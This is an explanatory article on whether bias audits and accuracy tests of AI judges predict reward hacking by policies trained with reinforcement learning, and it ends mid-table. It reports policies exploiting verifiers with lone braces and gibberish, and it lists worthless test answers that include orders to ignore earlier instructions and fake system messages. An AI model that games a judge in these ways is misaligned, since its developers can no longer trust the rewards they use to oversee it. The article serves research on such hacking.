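# Do bias tests of an AI judge predict what a model trained against it will exploit?

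## Judges, bias audits and what optimization does to a judge's errors

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, for instance by running the tests that come with a coding problem. Essays and medical advice have no such tests, so developers use a second model, the judge, to score them. The model being trained is the policy, and the starting policy is that model before training against the judge.

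Some of a judge's errors are systematic. A judge may score long answers above short ones of equal merit, or accept an answer that merely asserts its own correctness. Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, so it can reinforce the behaviors these errors reward along with real quality. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. Exploitation, more narrowly, means that optimization increases a behavior that the judge rewards but that does not serve the true goal.

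Developers therefore often test a judge for bias on a fixed collection of responses before training a model against it. They might predict from the results that the trained policy will exploit the largest measured bias, and that a bias too small to notice will be harmless. How accurate these predictions are depends on how optimization affects the judge's errors, which depends on quantities the test doesn't measure.

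### How a judge supplies reward

A reward model is a language model with an added output that returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred responses tend to get higher scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model for such data, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

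A general-purpose language model can also grade by a rubric, a list of criteria in plain words. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write this kind of judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a bias term and random noise. Reward hacking then means that the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stalls or falls.

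Verifiers have a narrower job. A verifier checks the policy's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, against a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer or 0 if it rejects it. Some verifiers accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as a correct answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies a set of such strings.

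### What a static audit measures

In a static audit, a researcher runs the judge on a set of responses fixed in advance, called the audit set, and optimizes nothing against the judge. The measured bias is how much a feature unrelated to quality changes the judge's score or verdict on those responses.

The cleanest design uses pairs of answers. The researcher takes an answer, writes a second version that differs in only one feature, such as an added sentence of self-praise, and has the judge score both. The average difference between the two scores is the score gap, written δ below. For a judge that only picks a winner, the corresponding number is the win rate of the version with the feature minus the 50% expected by chance.

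Without pairs, a researcher can measure how a judge's scores relate to features across ordinary responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a judge's "linear reliance" on a set of features as the coefficients of the linear formula that best approximates its scores on the audit set. They stress that these coefficients depend on the audit set as well as the judge, so the same judge will generally have different coefficients on other responses. This matters because training changes which responses the judge scores. They also prove that no score computed on the audit set alone can certify that a correction to a judge has worked.

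Auditors usually test a verifier by submitting worthless answers and measuring its false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts a given worthless answer as correct. Lyu and colleagues submitted each of their strings on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%.

Each of these numbers describes what the judge does when a response has the feature, but not how often a policy would produce such a response. The rate at which the starting policy shows the behavior is its propensity. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two quantities and base their forecasts on the product, which they call exposure.

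### Best-of-N, GRPO and the KL penalty

Best-of-N is the simplest way to optimize against a judge, and it involves no training. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. It can only choose among responses the starting policy already gives, so a behavior that appears once in a million responses will almost never appear in a sample of sixteen.

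Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization has moved a policy. Each response that the new policy produces has a probability under the new policy and another under the old. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, in nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the value for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N. It grows slowly with N, from about 6 nats at N = 1,000 to about 10 at N = 60,000.

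Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains the policy using the judge's scores. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy answers each question many times (64 in that work) and the judge scores every answer. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others for the same question.

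This changes how much a judge's errors affect training. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each response in a group of eight. If it accepts one, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5, and if it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero. An error therefore has the most effect on hard prompts, where other responses seldom earn reward, and no effect in a group where no response triggers it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If one response in eight has a feature the judge favors and the eight are otherwise level, that response's advantage is about 2.5 whether the score gap is 0.2 or 2. In real groups scores also vary for other reasons, so a large gap does stand out more, but the size of a bias is still much more loosely related to the strength of the training signal than an audit table suggests.

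Repeated updates can move a policy far from where it started. To limit this, trainers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the starting policy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and without it the policy can collapse onto a narrow range of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and Lamparth and colleagues set it to 0.02, while Lyu and colleagues used no penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), a system for mathematical reasoning with tools, also omitted the penalty to make exploration easier.

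The penalty may do less than intended. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy's true quality at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this finding could depend on training settings.

### From errors in the judge to behavior in the policy

Gao and colleagues also measured the combined effect of a judge's errors under optimization. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true goal, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized against the small ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Under best-of-N, the large model's score followed the curve d(a − bd), with a and b fitted to the data, and peaked at d = a/(2b). Under reinforcement learning it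 followed d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. The small model's score kept rising even after the large model's score had started to fall.

Simple random error cannot produce that fall. If the judge's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would raise both the reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances. The true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Either the noise was distributed differently or something else caused the fall.

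*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds a limit that comes from the judge's training data. With M comparisons in the data and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The paper's experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fit this closely. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that threshold by only about 0.7 nats.

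These laws describe total reward. Bias audits concern single features, and for a single feature the penalized objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Write π₀(y) for the starting policy's probability of response y to some prompt, π(y) for the new probability and r(y) for the reward. Shifting a little probability onto y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise a further shift from one response to another would raise the objective. Solving for π gives

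π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each response's new probability is its starting probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form through control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

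Now take a yes/no feature. The starting policy shows it in a share p of its responses, and the judge adds δ to the score of any response that has it. Suppose that all else is equal, meaning that the rest of the score has the same distribution with the feature as without. Summing the formula over the responses with the feature, and again over those without it, leaves a common factor that cancels in the ratio. What remains is

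new odds = p/(1 − p) · exp(δ/β).

The optimization multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(δ/β), so its effect depends only on the ratio of δ to β. This agrees with a general fact noted by Lamparth and colleagues, that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A score gap of 0.2 can therefore have a small or large effect, depending on how strongly the trainer optimizes.

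### A small common bias and a large rare one

In a constructed example, two features are considered separately. The judge gives feature A a bonus of δ = 0.2, and the starting policy shows it in 30% of responses. The judge gives feature B a bonus of δ = 2, but the starting policy shows it in only one in a million responses. A static audit with written pairs would rank B far above A because B's bonus is ten times as large.

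| Feature | Score gap δ | Starting rate p | Share at optimum, β = 0.2 | Share at optimum, β = 0.1 | Expected occurrences in 76,800 samples at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | about 54% | about 76% | 23,040 |
| B | 2 | 0.000001 | about 2% | about 99.8% | 0.08 |

At β = 0.2, the odds of A grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) and those of B by a factor of about 22,000, but B is still rare. At β = 0.1, the odds of B grow by a factor of about 485 million, and B dominates. B becomes more common than A when β falls below roughly 0.14.

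The flip happens roughly when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy falls below the bonus. A policy that showed B in every response would have moved log(1/p), or about 13.8 nats. At β = 0.2 the penalty for that move is 2.8, more than the bonus of 2; at β = 0.1 it is 1.4, less than the bonus. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy. So even with an exact δ from the audit, the forecast also requires p and β.

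Real training falls short of the ideal case because an algorithm such as GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, or 256 samples per step and 76,800 in total. At their starting rates, A would appear about 77 times per step and B an average of 0.08 times in the whole run. The chance of sampling B at all is about 7%, so training would probably never reinforce it, even though B makes up almost all of the optimum at β = 0.1. B lacks reachability, meaning that the policy doesn't sample it often enough within the training budget for reward to act on it.

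Best-of-N produces the same difference between A and B. If scores differ only because of A, the best of four responses has A about 76% of the time, the same rate as at the optimum for β = 0.1. The best of four has B about four times in a million.

Lyu and colleagues observed something close to case B when they trained an unaltered starting policy against a verifier they knew was easy to fool. Only 5 of the policy's 76,800 responses matched any of the known worthless patterns, and the policy did not learn to exploit the verifier.

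The example simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes all else is equal, which is seldom true of real features. A longer answer, for instance, often contains more correct content. Second, GRPO's optimum is slightly different from the one above. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives GRPO's stationary policies and finds that they weigh reward against the reference policy by a different rule from the exponential one. The exact percentages are therefore specific to the exponential formula, but the result still depends on what the policy samples in any method that learns from the policy's own responses.

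### Three forecasts that one audit might have to support

A developer with an audit table may want to know whether the policy will exploit a given bias, which bias it will exploit first, or how fast and how far the exploitation will grow. A measurement can predict one of these well and another badly. In a long enough run with β = 0.1, the policy would almost certainly exploit A first, because reward acts on A from the first step, but it would exploit B further if it ever began to produce B.

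Any answer to the first question holds only for the length of the training run, because a model that shows no exploitation in 300 steps may still show it by step 3,000. The other questions depend on onset, the training step at which a study first detects exploitation under its own stated rule. Lyu and colleagues measure the share of the policy's evaluation answers that show a given pattern and are wrong but accepted by the judge. They require this share to be at least five percentage points above its starting value in two successive evaluations. Wang and colleagues instead combine the gap between the biased and the clean score with the share of high-scoring responses that show the feature. Because the rules differ, onset steps from different studies are hard to compare directly.

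Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much the three answers can differ even when the size of the bias stays fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on eight combinations of feature and task, adding a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever a response showed the chosen feature. An audit would have measured the same bonus in all eight. The model learned to exploit it in six settings but not in the other two, and the researchers suggest this may be because the behavior was rare on those tasks. In the six settings, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On the instruction-following task alone, it began at step 116 for certain favored words, step 301 for a favored format and step 478 for self-praise. It tended to begin earlier where the feature was already correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps, though this pattern rests on only six runs.

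The features' speed of growth after onset followed yet another order. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The exception was the favored format, which had an earlier onset than self-praise but spread more slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format in 66% of trials and each of the others in at least 95%.

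## Accuracy on fixed response pairs and the policies that result

A bias audit usually isolates one feature at a time. The most common static audit is broader and measures accuracy, the share of stored response pairs in which a reward model scores the better response higher. If accuracy predicted how good a policy would be after training, developers could compare reward models without training a policy against each one. Researchers have tested this by optimizing policies against a range of reward models and comparing the results with the models' accuracy. They found a real but loose relationship that depends on the optimizer and on how closely the test resembles the training.

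### What accuracy counts

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first public toolkit for such tests. It contains prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and counts how often a reward model scores the better one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with new prompts written by people. It has 1,865 cases, and according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each has one good response and three bad ones, except in one subset for ties. A reward model must score the good response above all three others, so a random guess succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark on average, and part of that drop probably comes from the four-response format.

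*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a definition that covers both formats. For a prompt x with a better response y⁺ and worse responses y₁⁻ to y_K⁻, the reward model r is correct if r(x, y⁺) is greater than every r(x, y_k⁻). Accuracy is the share of examples on which this holds. It is popular partly because people only have to label the better response, not score its true quality. The paper objects to the underlying assumption that every disagreement between a reward model and the true goal does harm. Accuracy counts all errors equally, although they affect optimization in different ways.

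Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, and it weights each flaw by how often the flaw changes which response in a stored pair scores higher. If a flaw does this in one pair out of 200, it can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, however much it raises the reward model's score. But a policy in training can produce the same flaw far more often.

### Accuracy compared with trained policies

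To measure how much a reward model's errors hurt the resulting policy, a researcher has to know the true goal. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, therefore used artificial goals. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on preference data in which they had flipped a different share of the labels. Each model served in turn as the true goal, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimized a policy against each model and divided the gain in true score from optimizing against the stand-in by the gain from optimizing against the true goal. A ratio of 1 means that the stand-in's errors did not reduce the gain.

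The team used best-of-N and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. They ran PPO without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the gain ratio was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship. Squaring 0.61 suggests that accuracy accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the PPO rankings.

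For a developer who picks the most accurate reward model, the average reciprocal rank of the resulting policy is more useful. It would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It was 0.63 under best-of-N and 0.52 under PPO.

This setup is fairly favorable to accuracy as a predictor. All ten reward models shared a base model, and the deliberate differences between them came from random label errors, whereas reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic biases. The test also used the same prompts as the optimization. The correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent data points, because the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models.

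In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine public reward models by collecting human votes on the models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they labeled the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and another response, at a randomly drawn rank, as rejected. They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model for each reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones and does not sample new responses during training. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes.

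Accuracy on stored human comparisons from the same website predicted the votes best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

| Study | Reward models | Optimizer | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Best-of-N | Share of the possible gain in true score | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | PPO | Share of the possible gain in true score | 0.61 |
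| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 on Arena pairs, negative on RewardBench |

With nine data points, the usual approximation gives the 0.77 correlation a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the highest of many correlations, since the team compared a dozen metrics across a dozen domains, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

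A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. On a second test, where the task was to identify the correct answer to questions with checkable solutions, InternLM2-20B-Reward was right 63% of the time and the smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward 60%. Yet the policy trained with the smaller model had an Arena rating of 1204, compared with 1173 for the policy trained with the larger one, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The team had picked all nine reward models from the strong performers on RewardBench. Four of the nine resulting policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, though within the margin of error.

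That selection may help explain the negative correlation. Among reward models that all score well on a benchmark, the differences are small and may reflect features of the benchmark that don't matter elsewhere. So the result doesn't show that a reward model with poor RewardBench accuracy would train a better policy.

Reported results are better for later benchmarks. Malik and colleagues describe RewardBench 2 scores as highly correlated with performance in later use. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) replaces the single accuracy figure with six tests, each measuring how well a reward model's internal representations capture one dimension of preference. It reports a strong correlation between performance on these tests and how well aligned the resulting language models are. These results are evidence that fixed tests can predict a policy's overall quality, but a policy can improve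 overall while also learning to exploit a particular bias.

### The optimizer and the match between test and training

Accuracy therefore does predict outcomes under some conditions. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.77 both come from methods in which the reward model scores only responses from the starting policy. Best-of-N works this way by definition. In the DPO experiment, each reward model scored 128,000 responses from the starting policy before training began. The policy could not produce a new kind of response, receive a high score for it and then produce it more often. Under PPO it can, and the correlation was lower there in the one study that tried both kinds of method. Frick and colleagues caution that their result applies to their base model and to DPO, and that algorithms such as PPO may suffer more from overoptimization.

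The two studies also differ from each other, and from ordinary practice, in how closely the test matched the training. In the DPO experiment, the stored comparisons, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that agreed with Arena users about old responses therefore had a good chance of training a policy whose new responses they would like. RewardBench had no such connection to the outcome.

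Wen and colleagues deliberately varied how closely the test prompts matched the prompts used to measure the outcome. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for accuracy on mathematics prompts was 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. They suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO, which updates a single policy on all of them. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the correlation under PPO but had less effect under best-of-N.

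In these experiments, testing a reward model on response pairs sampled from the model being optimized did not reliably improve the correlation. It fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO.

The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-N contained a middling response and a poor one, while for PPO they contained a very good response and a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, so that the reward model has to distinguish between responses that are better than most of what the starting policy writes. An audit set drawn from the starting policy contains few such responses.

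Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation under PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.69 with the best measure of agreement.

Frick and colleagues found that the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when they summarized each reward model by the low end of its category scores instead of the average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. This is plausible, but the increase is too small to support it with only nine reward models, and DPO gives a policy little opportunity for that kind of exploitation. In a comparison of two verifiers of mathematics answers, the more accurate verifier produced the worse policy.

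### What accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise

Accuracy would be all a developer needed if a judge's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise. With variances σ_r² for the true reward (also normally distributed) and σ² for the noise, the share s of any gain in score that is a real gain in true reward would be

s = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

Wen and colleagues express accuracy under these assumptions as an integral and solve it numerically. It also has a closed form:

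accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

If a judge orders 75% of random pairs correctly, half of any gain in its score would be real improvement. That share would be about 90% for a judge with 90% accuracy, and only about 21% for one with 65%. Two judges with the same accuracy would always have the same share.

The experiments did not follow this rule. Pairs of reward models with similar accuracy on stored response pairs behaved very differently under best-of-N. When the true goal was the model trained on unflipped labels, the true score hardly fell as optimization increased. When the goal was a model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true score fell noticeably under almost every stand-in, so noise of that kind cannot be the only source of error.

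### An accurate judge whose scores barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) argues that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly. If the reward model gives the policy's own responses almost identical scores, the policy has little to learn from, even if it ranks them all correctly.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning computes its updates. For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the policy's responses y, of

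(r(y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y),

where r̄ is the average reward and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times a factor that depends only on the policy. If the standard deviation is close to zero, so is the gradient.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's responses to each prompt are good. Judge X always scores good responses 0.01 higher than bad ones, so its accuracy is 100%. Judge Y scores them 1 point higher on four prompts out of five and 1 point lower on the fifth, so its accuracy is 80%. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exponential formula for the optimum gives about 11% good responses under X and about 80% under Y. With β = 0.001, the share rises to more than 99.9% under X and stays at about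 80% under Y. In this example, the more accurate judge produces the better policy only if the optimization is strong enough to act on small score differences.

The best judge also depends on the policy, because the standard deviation is calculated over that policy's responses. A judge that separates poor answers from adequate ones may work well for training a weak policy but give nearly the same score to every answer from a strong policy whose answers are all adequate. A fixed set of responses therefore cannot represent both policies.

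This argument has two limits. GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so a small gap slows training only when other variation in the scores hides it. More importantly for exploitation, a judge's bias also adds to the variance of its scores, so high variance suggests that the policy will move but doesn't show whether it will move toward the true goal.

### Measuring reward variance before training

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They were training a language model to write mathematics, coding and software tasks that another model, the solver, could solve only some of the time. Running the solver on every new task was too slow, so they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen language model, to predict whether a task had the right difficulty. They used the probe's output as the reward.

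They concluded that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict successful training. (When a calibrated classifier gives cases a probability of 0.7, for example, 70% of them are positive.) Calibration was also a poor predictor in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with the outcome under best-of-N and 0.06 under PPO. Wolf and colleagues propose also checking reward variance under the base policy. Before training, they sample 512 outputs from the starting model, score each with the exact reward that training will use, and compute the variance.

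To test the measure, the researchers did a short training run with each of 12 probes. The correlation between variance and the gain in reward was 0.74 across all 12 probes and 0.95 among the six mathematics probes. Among the six coding probes, whose variances were all similar, it was −0.20. The researchers therefore recommend the measure only as a coarse check for rewards that hardly vary.

Even that may overstate the result, because the outcome was the gain in reward, and a reward with a wider range can show a larger gain for the same change in the policy. The full training runs are a better test because the team measured the true goal in them by running the solver on the finished tasks. The coding probes had the higher variances, and the share of suitable tasks roughly doubled in coding (from 10% to 20% with one solver and from 5% to 13% with another), while it grew by a factor of about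 1.7 in mathematics. But mathematics gained more in percentage points (17 and 11, against 10 and 7 for coding).

In the same runs, a reward with low accuracy was still useful. The selected probes had balanced accuracies, which weight the two classes equally, between 0.59 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On coding tasks, training with the probe raised the share of suitable tasks by 9.9 points, while training with the solver's real results raised it by 3.9. This is probably because only about one task in ten was suitable at the start. In a group of four, the real results would often identify no suitable task to reinforce, while the probe still gave the four tasks different scores. This supports the claim in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that departures from the true reward are not always harmful.

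The probes also had a side effect that neither accuracy nor variance predicted. With one coding probe, the share of tasks on the most common topic, sorting, rose from 32% to 74%.

### Five judges with the same rubric

Studies of accuracy mostly concern reward models that output a number. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, examined language models that grade by a rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO against each of five judges, using the same rubrics. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored between 0.345 and 0.406. The researchers did not first measure the judges' accuracy on stored responses, so the study can't directly test whether that accuracy predicts the differences between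 the trained policies.

No single ranking of the judges fits all the results. DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly tied for best on the medical test and worst on the science test, although the science differences are fragile. When the team repeated the science test with the answer choices in ten different orders, the five policies scored between 36.1% and 38.4%, close to the untrained model's 37.0%.

The judge's general capability did not determine how well the policy scored either. The policy trained against GPT-4o scored 33.5% on the medical test, and the one trained against the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 33.9%. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded that test. When a model from another developer graded the same answers, those scores fell to 28.5% and 30.8%, while the score of the policy trained against DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only slightly, which put it clearly ahead of both.

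An audit of individual ratings could also mislead by counting errors that do not affect training. In further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as joint judges, the two disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. It rated one answer 4.99 out of 5 even though the answer contradicted an explicit item in the rubric. A static audit would count such ratings as errors, but under GRPO, leniency can change what the policy learns only if it applies to some responses in a group and not others.

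Answer length depended heavily on the judge. On 1,000 of the medical prompts, 97% of answers from the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 16% for the policy trained against Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 4% for the untrained model. With answers cut off at about that length, the gpt-oss-120b policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. On the full test, which allowed answers about eight times as long, it scored 0.322 and ranked third of the five.

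## Math verifiers: a judge that failed the tests and was not exploited

When a mathematics problem has a single answer, a program can check the policy's answer with handwritten rules instead of a learned judge. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects correct answers written in a form the rules don't cover. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rules marked a model's answer of 45° wrong because the reference answer was π/4.

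Learned verifiers can recognize such answers, and the team trained policies against several of them. In the team's tests, one verifier accepted worthless answers at high rates, but the policy trained against it did not exploit it. The team had also fine-tuned this verifier to make it more accurate, and the policy trained against the fine-tuned version did exploit it.

### How accurate the verifiers were

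A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets, while recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. On a broader set of questions that included physics and finance, recall was 0.35 to 0.58. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which the researchers attribute to the complex problems that only those models solve. During training with GRPO, if a verifier rejects one correct answer in a group and accepts another, the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected one.

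To measure accuracy, the team drew 1,000 problems from each of the four datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labeled whether each response matched the reference answer. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with human labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). The team then tested the learned verifiers on the answers that a rule-based checker from Hugging Face had not accepted, since the learned verifiers would judge only these answers during training.

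DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, averaged 0.68 precision and 0.49 recall on these answers. To improve it, the team sampled several of its verdicts for each answer in a separate set, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. The resulting model, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had a precision of 0.73 and recall of 0.62.

Random guessing had a precision of 0.17 on the same answers, so about one in six was correct. A rough calculation from these averages suggests each verifier accepted about 5% of the wrong answers. If so, the fine-tuned verifier was better mainly because it recognized more correct answers.

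During training, the team used a hybrid design in which the learned verifier judges only the answers that the rules reject. On DeepScaleR, the main training dataset, the hybrid had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.968 with the base verifier, and 0.983 and 0.973 with the fine-tuned verifier. Based on these scores, there is almost no reason to expect training to turn out differently with the two verifiers. Precision is high mostly because the rules settle the easy cases. But the rules don't protect against worthless answers, because every answer they reject goes to the learned verifier.

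### What happened in training

Every run started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The team trained it using GRPO without a KL penalty, with 1,024 problems per iteration and eight responses per problem. One run used the rules alone, and others combined the rules with the base verifier, the fine-tuned verifier or general-verifier, a model that other researchers had trained to check answers. The team's public release, hkust-nlp's *RL-Verifier-Pitfalls* (2025), contains one trained policy for each of these four setups.

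To detect exploitation, the researchers compared the training reward with a reference reward that had no effect on training. At each saved checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 sampled training problems and used GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the reference reward.

With the fine-tuned verifier, the two rewards diverged around iteration 450, after about 3.7 million responses. The training reward jumped, benchmark accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. With the base verifier or the rules alone, the two rewards stayed close.

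In most of its exploits, the policy submitted either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. The fine-tuned verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so the researchers could see how a brace earned reward. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3, and the verifier interpreted the lone brace as a set containing 0.3, then treated that set as equivalent to the number. In effect, it filled in the missing answer from the reference. In an example with gibberish, the verifier's reasoning only copied the string before the verifier declared it equivalent to the reference answer.

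The fine-tuned verifier also produced a worse policy than the base verifier. The best checkpoint from its run averaged 55.6% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the base verifier, 57.0% for general-verifier and 55.0% for the rules alone. Choosing the best checkpoint hides most of the damage, since that checkpoint can come from before the collapse.

Policies also exploited the fine-tuned verifier on two more datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the rewards diverged at step 400, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for training with the rules alone. On the broader set of science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. Training with the rules alone gave 41.4%. The researchers did not use the base verifier on either dataset, so the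 evidence that it resists exploitation comes from a single run.

### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

The accuracy tests had used models' attempts to solve the problems, which rarely consist of a single brace. So after seeing the policy's outputs, Huang and colleagues built a second test from 471 DeepScaleR problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer. For each problem, they picked one answer of each kind at random and recorded whether the verifier accepted it.

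Two of the kinds, stray symbols and random characters, have no content. Several others only assert that the answer is correct, using a single word, a repeated phrase, another language, look-alike letters, or web or LaTeX markup. Some add a claim of authority or a sham explanation with no mathematics. The rest address the grader directly, with a planted verdict, an order to ignore earlier instructions or a fake system message.

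Lyu and colleagues later added a fourteenth kind, the bare reasoning openers that Zhao and colleagues had found.

Most verifiers that write out their reasoning accepted some of these answers, and a larger model was not always safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, but the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%, including 37.8% of the sham explanations. The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without written reasoning, accepted almost none of them. In a further training run with the larger xVerify model, xVerify-3B-Ia, the training reward never exceeded the reference reward by more than 0.004.

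The table compares the four learned verifiers that the team used in training.

| Learned verifier | Precision / recall on answers the rules rejected | Worthless answers accepted, average of 13 kinds | Stray symbols accepted | Gibberish accepted | Result on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (base) | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | 23.6% | 20.8% | No exploitation |
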